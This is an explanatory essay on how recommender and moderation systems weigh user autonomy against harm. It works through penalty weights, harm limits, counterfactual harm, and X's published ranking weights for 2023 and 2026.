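# Trading off user autonomy against harm prevention in recommender and moderation systems

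## What feeds and moderation systems decide, and what autonomy and harm mean here

A recommender system is software that picks which posts, videos, songs or products a person sees on a platform, and in what order. A moderation system finds material that breaks the law or the platform's rules and acts on it. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, defines both, and Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reproduces the definitions. Under the Act, a recommender is any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to users or to set its order or prominence, including in search results. Content moderation is anything a provider does, by machine or by hand, to detect and deal with illegal content or content that conflicts with its terms.

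Feeds and moderation systems both restrict people to prevent harm. A feed that ranks a post lower shows readers less of something they might have chosen and gives the author a smaller audience. Removing the post takes away that choice and that audience entirely. Platforms accept these restrictions because some posts hurt the viewer or somebody else. How much choice to give up for how much safety is a moral question, but nobody can answer it post by post on a large platform, so engineers write an answer into formulas that software applies.

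### How software builds a feed

Large platforms hold far more items than anyone has time to see. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2024 survey by Stray, Halevy and colleagues from universities and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a design that many real systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment. A ranking model scores each candidate. Finally, a re-ranking step compares the leading items with one another so that a single author or topic does not fill the screen.

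The scores are based on predictions about what the user will do. Facebook's Feed uses more than 100 prediction models, many of which Meta lists. They predict such things as how likely the user is to click on a post, comment on it, share it, hide it or watch its video, and how long the user will watch. The models use thousands of signals, including the phone's battery level, the time the user usually spends looking at photos, and the number of confirmed rule violations on the poster's account. Much of the evidence comes from other people. In collaborative filtering, the system infers what a user will like from the past choices of users with similar histories. Content-based filtering uses features of the items, such as a film's length and cast. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) explains that large services such as Netflix and Amazon combine the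 two.

A formula then combines the predictions into one score, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified example in which a predicted like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking post A, a 5% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it. Leaving aside the example's other terms, A scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45. Post B's chances are 10%, 2% and 5%, so it scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.50 = 0.66. B ranks higher even though the user is half as likely to like it, because whoever set the weights decided that a share should count as much as ten likes. The full example also subtracts points for probable clickbait, fake accounts and low-quality news.

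The For You feed on X has the same basic structure. X says a model estimates engagement probabilities for each post, whether from an account the user follows or from the wider platform, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. The company published the code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

The industry calls clicking, liking, sharing, replying and watching "engagement". Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that occurs in users' ordinary use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Platforms know that this correlation can be weak. Facebook, for example, also surveys users on whether particular posts were worth their time, and trains models to predict the answers.

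### How moderation works beside the feed

Moderation also starts with a prediction. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it, or send it to a human reviewer. Demoting a post means showing it to fewer people, or lower in the feed, without removing it. Meta sums up its options as "remove, reduce and inform", where informing means adding a label or a warning. The remaining option is to leave the post alone.

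As a hypothetical example, a system might immediately remove a post with a 0.98 probability of violation, rank one at 0.70 lower in the feed until a reviewer checks it, and leave one at 0.05 where it is. In *How We Review Content* (2020), Meta tied automatic removal to an "extremely high likelihood of violation". Reviewers cannot read everything, so Meta orders their queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

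The second review of a doubtful post may now come from another model instead of a person. Wallace (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that by June 2026 large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had taken over about half of Meta's review requests. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still write the rules, test the models and make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account.

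Ranking and moderation also share predictions. Facebook's ranking signals include how likely a post is to contain nudity, graphic violence or another violation, so a post can be ranked lower even when the estimate is too low to trigger removal. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the company recommends posts from accounts a user doesn't follow only if they meet both its Community Standards and its separate Recommendation Guidelines. A post can therefore be allowed on Facebook and visible to the author's followers but never be recommended to anyone else.

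A classifier produces a false positive when it acts against a post that breaks no rule, and a false negative when it leaves a violating post up. Meta illustrates the difficulty of avoiding both errors with three nearly identical images. The first carries a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third changes two words in the headline, making it true. A system that matches images too loosely will take down the true version along with the false one, while a system that matches them too strictly will miss the screenshot.

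Whole accounts, as well as individual posts, can be false positives. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, during a national day of action meant to encourage early voting. Organisers told reporters that the account was down for about 90 minutes and that its administrators could not get back in for several hours. A Meta spokesman first attributed the suspension to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Wallace writes, the spokesman instead said that network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Under either explanation, the software reacted to a pattern of activity, and nobody had found anything wrong with what the coalition was saying.

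### Four senses of autonomy

Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life, but engineers need a more precise definition. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, pointed out that researchers had mathematical definitions of fairness and privacy, but no definition of autonomy that they could measure in a recommender. Varshney began with medical ethics, where autonomy requires liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity for intentional action). Varshney then looked for a measurable definition in self-determination theory, a branch of psychology that treats autonomy as a basic need and defines it as flexibility and control over processes and outcomes. Psychologists in that field use a questionnaire, the Index of Autonomous Functioning, to gauge how well people's behavior fits their sense of who they are, how interested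 they are in their own experience, and how easily outside pressure sways them. Averaging the scores of a system's users gives a measure of the system. Varshney left open whether a formula could capture the same idea without human subjects.

Work before and since has distinguished several ideas of autonomy, four of which bear on feeds. The least demanding is choice, which requires only that people get what they pick. By this standard, a feed that serves more of whatever someone clicks on does well almost automatically. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) think this standard asks much too little, because someone who chooses on a whim or in blind deference to authority has options and uses them but still does not govern their own life.

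Stray and colleagues use "control" to mean that users can choose what they see, set the kind and degree of personalisation, and understand how the results are produced. Facebook offers a "Show less" button, a tab that puts the newest posts first, and a "Reduce" setting that changes how strongly the system demotes problematic or low-quality posts. Users' sense of control can differ from the control they have. Stray and colleagues mention placebo controls, which can please users without changing anything, and working controls whose large effects users fail to notice. They reserve "agency" for control over the rest of one's life, such as finding a course or a job, which is a narrower use than Varshney's.

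A third idea is endorsement on reflection. It goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished first-order desires, the things we spontaneously want, from second-order desires, the wants we want to have. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to work as one every day, but she does not endorse that want. Feeds have trouble with this because behaviour does not reveal whether someone endorses a want. Brown imagines someone who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The log would be the same whether they enjoyed the video, found it eye-catching but regard such videos as a waste of time, watched it out of hatred, or stopped because their spouse had started talking to them.

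Philosophers disagree about whether endorsing one's motives is enough for autonomy. On the views that Bonicalzi and colleagues call internalist, people act autonomously when they act from motives they recognise as their own. Externalist views add a test that others can apply, which is whether the person responds to good reasons. Internalists have trouble with cases where someone has been manipulated into endorsing the motive they act on. Externalists need a non-arbitrary way to distinguish influences that undermine autonomy from the ordinary influences of life.

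That leaves freedom from manipulation. Laitinen and Sahlgren take their definition from the philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues, who say manipulative technology imposes hidden influences on people by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Coercion instead changes a person's options without interfering with their reasoning, while persuasion appeals openly to that reasoning with arguments and incentives. On this account, a recommendation isn't manipulative just because it changes what someone does. Bonicalzi and colleagues agree that nobody is ever free of outside influence, and they also distinguish autonomy as a capacity from autonomy as a right. Clickbait that experienced users see through doesn't damage their capacity to decide, but whoever built it still violates their right to autonomy by treating them as something to exploit.

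The four can conflict in a case that Stray and colleagues raise. Suppose a system can infer that a viewer has an eating disorder, and suppose research indicates that dieting videos make things worse for such people. The viewer keeps opening dieting videos and has pressed "Show more" on several, so choice and control both favour showing them. On reflection, the same viewer might wish never to have seen one, so endorsement favours leaving them out. If the platform quietly drops the videos, it influences the viewer in a way the viewer cannot see, and hidden influence is half of what makes manipulation objectionable. Telling the viewer would remove the secrecy, but it would also reveal that the platform has guessed at a diagnosis.

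### Whose harm, and whose restriction

Feed and moderation decisions involve speakers, third parties and the platform as well as the viewer. Speakers lose an audience when the system demotes or removes their posts, and the No Kings suspension first affected a speaker. Third parties may not use the platform at all. The hate speech and disinformation that Myanmar's military spread on social media about the Rohingya minority endangered them whether or not they had accounts. Stray and colleagues give a milder example, in which a feed sends crowds to a formerly obscure place and the residents have to live with the result. The platform has its own interests, usually in revenue, and also sets the terms for everyone else.

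Whether a restriction is paternalistic depends on whom it protects. Withholding a dieting video from a viewer for their own good is paternalism, which Laitinen and Sahlgren describe as benevolently deciding for another person, based on one's own judgement of what is best for them. They say this violates self-determination when the person is an adult, since adults have the developed capacity to decide. Children have not fully developed that capacity, so the objection is weaker for them. Taking down a post that incites violence against a neighbour can be a mistake, or unfair to the speaker, but it does not override anyone's judgement about their own good. Preventing harm to others is also the only reason for which John Stuart Mill would let society coerce an adult.

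Some restrictions both prevent harm to others and are paternalistic. If a platform removes a dieting video for everyone, the video's maker loses an audience so that viewers are protected. The removal is also paternalistic towards those viewers, many of whom asked for the video. Hiding dieting videos at a viewer's request is different, because the viewer has consented and the restriction applies only to them.

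In the formulas, restrictions take four forms. A penalty subtracts predicted harm, multiplied by a weight, from a post's score, so a somewhat harmful post can still appear if its predicted value is high enough. A threshold triggers an action such as removal once the estimated probability of a violation passes a fixed number. A limit caps the harm in what the system shows, and the system picks the most valuable selection within that cap. A user setting lets the viewer choose one of these numbers, as Facebook's "Reduce" does with the strength of demotion.

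## Subtracting predicted harm from predicted value

The penalty is the simplest of the four restrictions. For each post, the system predicts a value V, such as the probability that the user will click, and a harm H, such as the probability that the post will hurt somebody. It then sorts posts by

score = V − λH.

The penalty weight λ sets how much predicted value the system will give up to avoid one unit of predicted harm. If V is the probability of a click and H is the probability of harm, λ = 3.5 means giving up 3.5 percentage points of click probability to avoid one percentage point of harm probability. The value of λ depends on the units of V and H, so a team that switches from measuring harm as a fraction to a percentage has to divide λ by 100 to keep the same feed. A model that overestimates every risk by a factor of two has the same effect as doubling λ.

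Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, with clicks as V and the user's choice of a harmful item as H. They warn that the penalty may have no effect if the system doesn't account for how recommendations change users' preferences.

### Three posts and one weight

Suppose a platform has room for one of three posts. Their scores at three settings of λ are as follows.

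| Post | Value | Harm | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3.5 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.550 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.565 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.575 | 0.50 |

Switching from A to C lowers value by 0.15 and harm by 0.05, a ratio of 3. Switching from C to B lowers value by another 0.15 but harm by only 0.04, a ratio of 3.75. The system makes each switch once λ exceeds the value lost per unit of harm avoided, so A ranks first for λ below 3, C between 3 and 3.75, and B above 3.75.

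Between 0 and 1,000, changing λ therefore affects the feed only in the narrow range from 2.9 to 3.8. Raising λ from 2.9 to 3.8 cuts harm tenfold and value by a third.

### How a limit on harm leads to the same formula

A manager might prefer to maximize value while keeping expected harm at or below some level L. Under certain conditions, this policy leads to the same score.

Bariya (2026), in *Duality in Optimization*, explains the link by treating a limit as an extreme penalty, which is zero within the limit and infinite beyond it. Such a penalty is hard to optimise, so mathematicians replace it with a linear one, which subtracts λ for each unit of harm above the limit L and adds λ for each unit below it. The objective becomes V − λ(H − L), or V − λH + λL. Since λL is the same for every option, it cannot affect the choice, which leaves V − λH.

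Converting a penalty into a limit requires no special conditions. An option with the highest score at a given λ is also the most valuable option when harm is limited to that option's level, because any option with more value and no more harm would have scored higher. Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963) established this for any set of options and called the method "fail-safe" because every solution it finds is a true one. But the method may not find a solution for every limit.

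*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, gives the standard sufficient conditions for converting a limit on harm into a λ. The problem must be convex, which here means that an option midway between two others has at least the average of their values and at most the average of their harms. At least one option must also fall strictly below the limit, though in linear problems an option that just meets it is enough. A platform that can show posts at whatever frequencies it likes has a linear problem, because its average value and average harm are weighted averages of the posts' values and harms.

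The λ that corresponds to a harm limit is its shadow price, the value lost per unit of harm avoided when the limit tightens slightly. Suppose the platform must keep average harm at 0.03. Its best policy is to show B half the time and C half the time, for an average value of 0.675. If the limit tightens to 0.02, the best mix is three parts B to one part C, for an average value of 0.6375. The platform loses 0.0375 of value to avoid 0.01 of harm, so the shadow price is 3.75. At that λ, B and C have equal scores, so the platform has to use the limit as well as the scores to decide how often to show each.

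For limits between 0.05 and 0.10, the shadow price is 3. Above 0.10 it is zero, because the platform can show A all the time without exceeding the limit. At exactly 0.05 there is no single shadow price, since tightening the limit lowers the best achievable value by 3.75 per unit, while loosening it raises that value by only 3 per unit. Boyd and Vandenberghe's formula for the shadow price doesn't apply at this point because it requires the best achievable value to change smoothly with the limit.

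Whoever sets a limit on harm therefore also sets how much weight harm gets against value, perhaps without calculating it. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) suggests measuring such weights by experiment, changing a budget by about 5% in otherwise identical groups and dividing the change in welfare by the change in the budget. Its budgets cover payments to creators and early exposure for their work, but a platform could do the same with a limit on harm. Software can also adjust the weight, λ, while it makes recommendations. The system in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) builds a recommendation list one item at a time and updates λ after each choice, according to how well the list so far meets a required level of a second goal.

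### A post that no weight selects

If C's value were 0.70 instead of 0.75, C would outscore A only if λ were above 4, and it would outscore B only if λ were below 2.5. No λ meets both conditions, so C would never rank first. A would rank first for λ below about 3.33, and B would rank first above that.

C is still a reasonable choice. Neither of the other posts has both more value and less harm, so C is efficient, or Pareto optimal. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls efficient options that no set of weights can select "unsupported". *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) explains that positive weights always lead to an efficient option, but only convexity guarantees that some set of weights leads to each one. A short list of posts isn't convex, so C has no such guarantee.

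A limit of 0.05 on each post does select C, since it rules out A and C is worth more than B. If the limit applies to average harm instead, the platform can do better by showing A 44% of the time and B 56%, which gives an average harm of 0.05 and an average value of about 0.73. In the standard theory, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises, every λ gives an upper bound on the average value possible within the limit. The tightest bound here is 0.73, at a λ of about 3.33. The mix of A and B reaches that bound, but the best single post within the limit, C, has a value of only 0.70.

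The mix isn't a better policy just because its average is higher. Anyone shown A faces twice the harm that the per-post limit would allow, and the platform meets the limit on average harm only because it shows other people B. A per-post limit suits a designer who thinks nobody should face more than a 5% risk from any one post, while a limit on the average suits one who cares about the total number of people hurt.

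The next table compares these rules with strict priority, under which the less harmful post always wins and value only breaks ties.

| Rule | Choice if C is worth 0.75 | Choice if C is worth 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with λ = 3.5 | C | B |
| Limit of 0.05 on each post | C | C |
| Limit of 0.05 on average | C | A 44% of the time, B 56% |
| Strict priority to less harm | B | B |

Recent work on ranking has the same gap. In *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026) reorder feeds to favour credible posts. They define a post's credibility as the probability that a random human rater would judge it not to be misinformation. When the platform's own values are available, they sort posts by value plus a weight times credibility, which gives the same order as subtracting that weight times the probability of misinformation. They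 say that varying the weight produces every Pareto optimal ordering, but C at 0.70 is a counterexample.

Bayiz and colleagues trade credibility against how far posts move from their original places when the platform's values are hidden, as they would be from a browser extension. On data from X, their method came within 7% of the best trade-off on both goals. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes how engineers working on Pinterest's home feed vary a weight in a similar way and let staff pick a point on the resulting curve, though neither of their two goals is a harm. The gap matters more for what one person sees on one screen than for averages over millions of users, because over that many users one λ selects different posts for different people and the totals can land close to almost any limit.

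### What goes into H

A harm score can multiply the probability of a violation by its severity and the number of people exposed. A score based only on probability would rank a post that is probably spam as worse than one with a small chance of being a credible death threat. Suppose a designer gives spam a severity of 1 and the threat a severity of 100. A post with a 50% chance of being spam then has an expected harm of 0.5 per viewer, while a post with a 2% chance of being a threat has an expected harm of 2. The second post scores higher because of the severities, which no classifier can supply. Who should choose them, and λ, is a question of values.

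A post's exposure depends on its position in the feed as well as its audience. Bayiz and colleagues assume that a user has the same chance of leaving the feed at every post, so the probability of seeing a post shrinks by a constant factor with each place down the list. Demoting a post therefore reduces its expected harm, H, by reducing its exposure. If 20% of users leave at each post, moving a post from first place to tenth cuts both by about 87%.

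The score has to use expected harm because nobody knows in advance which posts will do damage. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the reasoning with a doctor choosing among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first will probably relieve the complaint without fully curing it. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and one will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The first drug is the sensible choice, even though the doctor knows that one of the others would work better.

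Some harms are harder to express as a single number. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi sort the harms of recommenders by whether they reduce someone's utility or violate someone's rights, and by whether they are immediate or only a risk. An irrelevant recommendation is an immediate loss of utility. Careless security that could expose sensitive information puts people's right to privacy at risk. Milano and colleagues note that designers usually account for utility, arguably because it is easier to implement. A formula can subtract points for a privacy violation, but then enough clicks could offset the violation.

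A negative weight can also express taste. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) lets users weight values such as caring and dominance from −1 to 1. A tweet that strongly supports caring might score 6 for one user and −6 for another. Letting users choose the sign works for reading preferences, but it would make no sense for a post that endangers a third party, because the reader's choice doesn't change the danger.

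### Harm compared with what would have happened otherwise

People who feel miserable after watching a video might have felt miserable anyway. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a statistical definition of harm that separates these cases from those in which the video caused the misery. It starts from a common account in philosophy, that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it.

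Let a be the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U the person's utility, meaning how good things are for them. Let ā be a default action to compare against, and y* an outcome that could have followed it. When the possible outcomes form a list, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* would have followed ā, given a, x and y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every y*. The formula takes each way things could have gone under the default, counts how much better off the person would have been, and weights the result by its probability. Cases where the person would have been worse off count as zero, so a benefit to one patient cannot cancel a harm to another.

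Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. Treatment 1 has a harm of 0 because it kills nobody, while treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1 because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment. Treatment 1 therefore scores higher on the harm-averse objective, U − λh, for any positive λ.

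Here λ sets how much extra weight harm gets, because U already counts harm once. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected gain in utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. At λ = 0 the system therefore gives harm and benefit equal weight, and at λ = 100 it gives harm 101 times the weight of benefit. An engagement score built on clicks doesn't already subtract harm, so setting λ = 0 there means ignoring harm.

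Their main theorem is about what they call factual objectives, which depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome that occurred, such as clicks minus complaints. The theorem assumes a default action and two others, where no action's worst outcome is at least as good as another's best. Then for any factual objective, some change in how actions affect outcomes will make maximising that objective lead to needless harm, even if engineers retrain the system under the new conditions. Harm is needless when another action would have done less harm without lowering expected utility. Maximising U − λh never leads to needless harm for any λ above zero.

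In a financial example of this problem, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could add a guaranteed $10 to whatever she earns. If the assistant penalises variance, it never does this. It reduces or cancels her investment instead, because its objective doesn't distinguish losses the assistant causes from ordinary market swings.

The theorem proves that a damaging change exists, but not how often one occurs on a real platform. The alternative also requires knowledge that platforms usually lack. Suppose 20% of people feel low after the default feed, and 20% feel low after a certain video. If they are the same people, the video does no harm. If half of those who feel low after the video would have felt fine after the default feed, and the video cheers up an equal number of others, its harm is 0.1, counting a drop from fine to low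 as one unit. A randomised experiment would produce the same averages in both cases, so it could show only that the harm is between 0 and 0.2.

Richens and colleagues tested their objective on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to pooled data from randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was no drug. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ = 0 and 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Harm rose steeply near the most effective dose, so a somewhat lower dose cut harm by 90% and the drug's effect by 2%. Halving the harm reduced the drug's effect by only 0.2%.

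Lowering the dose slightly loses little benefit because the benefit curve flattens near its peak. A feed might have a similar curve if engineers can gradually vary how much risky material it contains, but it doesn't have to. In the three-post example, even the first reduction in harm removes a sixth of the value.

Whether an action counts as harmful can depend on the default it is compared with. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* considers a case in which Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. If the default is that she gives him nothing, she hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him by not doing so. Similarly, a feed that leaves out a helpline for a distressed user does no harm compared with an empty screen, but it may do harm compared with a feed that includes one. Beckers,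 Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), compare the outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about where to set it.

Another case in the appendix is relevant to the excuse that users would have found the material elsewhere. Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. Bob is no worse off overall, but Alice has clearly harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach this conclusion by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and measuring only the direct effect of Alice's. If direct harm is what matters, a platform that shows someone a harmful video can't excuse itself by saying that a rival would have shown it a minute later.

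The value lost by reducing harm also depends on the baseline. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) took viewing histories from a panel of US adults and had three language models reorder the videos YouTube recommended alongside each video watched. The main analysis covers sessions in which people had been watching right-leaning videos. On YouTube's own list, a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above a randomly chosen other video 48% of the time. When the prompt asked only for personalisation, the figure was 61% with GPT-4o-mini, 62% with Qwen3.8 and 50% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt also asked the models to broaden the selection and demote such material, the figures fell to 43%, 29% and 24% respectively.

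The safer lists lost most of the personalised lists' gain in similarity to what people went on to watch. They were no less similar than YouTube's list, but that is a weak baseline because YouTube doesn't rank for similarity and scored no better than chance on it. The harm labels were also rough, since human reviewers agreed with only 62% of the model's "problematic" labels. The prompt contains no λ, and the same wording reduced harm by very different amounts from one model to the next, so readers can't determine the exchange rate between value and harm from the prompt.

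### Harms that should not have a price

Many people think some harms can't be justified by any amount of benefit. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) gives the example of sacrificing one person's life for the trivial pleasures of others, which seems wrong however many people would enjoy them. But if value is summed over all users, that trade gets a positive score for any finite λ once the audience is large enough. This is a serious objection because platforms have audiences large enough for tiny pleasures to add up.

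Giving harm prevention strict priority avoids trading it off against value. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) describes a version where every item is labelled harmful or harmless, and a language model reorders the list to put all the harmful items last. If value runs from 0 to 1 and harm is either 0 or 1, subtracting λ times harm from value separates the two groups in the same way for any λ above 1. Strict priority is possible here only because the labels have already turned uncertain predictions into a yes or a no.

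Without that step, strict priority fails, because nearly every post has some small chance of contributing to a serious harm. If any difference in that chance outranks any difference in value, a post with a risk of one in a billion ranks below one with a risk of one in two billion, regardless of which post users want. Conversely, a ban that applied only when harm was certain would almost never apply, since almost nothing is certain.

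One remedy is to ban anything whose probability of grave harm exceeds some threshold, but risks that each fall below the threshold can combine to exceed it. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrate this problem with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, perhaps deliberately and perhaps not. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. If an absolute rule against killing the innocent applies only above some probability of innocence, then shooting each of several such skiers might be permissible even though at least one of them is very probably innocent. Similarly, if twenty posts in a feed each carry an independent 5% risk of harm, they all pass a 5% limit, yet the chance that at least one does harm is 64%. Applying the limit to the whole session solves this, but then whether a post may appear depends on how long the user keeps scrolling.

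In defense of absolute rules, *Moral priorities under risk* argues that strict priorities can guide risky choices satisfactorily. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves results about which kinds of theory with moral constraints can do so. Bartha and DesRoches, in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, modify the mathematics of decision theory to give priority to avoiding catastrophe. Their model needs a threshold that separates catastrophic outcomes from the rest.

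The argument from risk therefore shows that software can't apply even an absolute ban without a risk threshold, so in practice the ban becomes a limit on risk. Choosing the threshold involves a trade, since a team that raises it from 1% to 2% so that more posts get through has accepted more risk in return for more value. The argument doesn't prove that enough amusement can outweigh a death.

Unlike a penalty, a limit still excludes a harmful post however valuable it is. But harm below the limit doesn't affect a post's ranking, so a post at 0.049 is treated the same as one at zero. Using a limit for the gravest harms and a penalty for the rest addresses both problems, much as platforms already combine removal with demotion. A limit can also leave a feed short of posts when too many candidates exceed it. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), which caps the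 unwanted items in a set of recommendations, uses what people have already consumed to refill the set.

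## The weights that real feeds have used

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Researchers told Engadget that the code X released in early 2026 did little to explain how the platform works. A version from May showed how the software fits together but not its settings, and X added the weights in August. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) reproduces them, and the main figures match those in Social Media Today and in JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code.

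The largest positive weight is 20, for copying a post's link. Replying to a post, quoting it and sending it in a direct message each get 5, following the author gets 4, reposting 1 and liking 0.5. Reporting a post gets −234, muting its author −58.8, pressing "not interested" −43.2 and blocking the author −31.2. Muting counts nearly twice as much as blocking, which is odd if the weights measure how strongly people object.

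### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

The weights multiply about sixty probabilities for each post, each a prediction about what one particular viewer will do. A claim soon went around that one report cancels out 468 likes, based on dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5, but this wrongly treats the weights as points for actual reports and likes. Social Media Today encourages the same mistake by describing a copied link as worth around 20 points.

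Suppose a viewer has a 4% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.2% chance of copying the link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Leaving out the other predictions, the score is

0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.002 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.020 + 0.050 + 0.040 − 0.023 = 0.087.

A second viewer might be just as likely to like, reply and copy, but have a 0.05% chance of reporting the post. The penalty would then grow to 0.117, outweighing the positive part of the score and lowering the total to −0.007 for that viewer. The post's score for the first viewer would not change.

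This sum doesn't include the number of likes and reports a post already has. If 468 people like a post and one person reports it, the formula subtracts nothing for that report. The ratio of 468 applies to predictions about a single viewer: raising the chance of a report by 0.01 percentage points lowers the score as much as raising the chance of a like by 4.68 percentage points increases it. In the notation of the penalised objective, the ratio is λ when V is the chance of a like and H is the chance of a report. Past reports can still hurt a post indirectly. As JOPR points out, a coordinated campaign of reports might affect the model's training or trigger moderation, and the scoring formula doesn't rule that out.

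Rare actions have large weights partly by design, because the weights reflect how often people perform an action as well as how much X values it, according to a comment in the code. If viewers like one post in 40 and report one in 20,000, predicted likes add 0.0125 to the average post's score and predicted reports subtract 0.0117. The two signals then have about equal influence, although likes are 500 times as common.

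This makes it hard to read the weights as X's judgment of how good or bad each action is. In an expected-value calculation, a weight should measure only that, because the probability already accounts for how rare the action is. X's weights mix value with frequency, so nobody can tell from −234 how bad X considers a report to be. The same mixture might explain why a mute outweighs a block.

The penalty also depends only on the viewer's own objections, so a post that stirs up hatred of a minority loses almost nothing when X scores it for people who enjoy such posts and would never report them. Any protection for third parties has to come from other parts of the system.

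### Looser rules for accounts the user follows

The weighted sum only orders the posts. If a post's total is negative, X rescales it to a narrow band just above zero, which ranks the post below every post with a non-negative total but does not remove it. A separate visibility system then decides whether to show each post, hide it behind a warning that the viewer can tap through, or drop it. Because this system will drop some posts, the ranker picks 50 to fill 35 places.

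X's visibility system has one set of rules for posts from accounts the viewer follows and another for posts from strangers. JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only to posts from strangers. X can therefore drop a post from the feeds of people who don't follow the author and still show it to those who do.

JOPR uses spam filters to explain the difference. A filter tuned to catch nearly all spam also catches many innocent posts. If X wrongly filters out a stranger's post, the viewer misses a recommendation they never asked for, and thousands of others could replace it. When the viewer follows the author, the same error hides something they asked to receive. The looser rules therefore give weight to the viewer's choice without adding a term for autonomy to the score.

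Following an account is a rough form of consent, though. Someone may have followed it years ago for its recipes, and that choice now counts as consent to whatever it posts about vaccines. A follower's consent also can't justify looser checks on a post that endangers other people, since the followers may be the ones who would act on it.

X favours followed accounts in the ranking too. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, so that post needs a starting score a third higher to match an original post from a followed account. X applies the same multiplier to replies and reposts by followed accounts.

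### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Twitter (now X) first published ranking weights in spring 2023. The software vendor PostEverywhere lists them, citing Twitter's documentation.

| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | none |
| Copying the link | none | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
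| Negative feedback | −74 | mute −58.8, "not interested" −43.2, block −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A like has the same weight in both years. The weight of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, and the penalty for a report fell from 738 times to 468 times. Relative to a reply, however, the penalty for a report rose from 27 times to 47 times. Whether X has become more lenient towards posts that people report therefore depends on what other reactions those posts attract. For example, a provocative post with a 5% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report would have scored 0.31 with the 2023 weights and scores 0.02 with the 2026 weights, counting only those two terms. The comparison is approximate because the prediction models have also changed.

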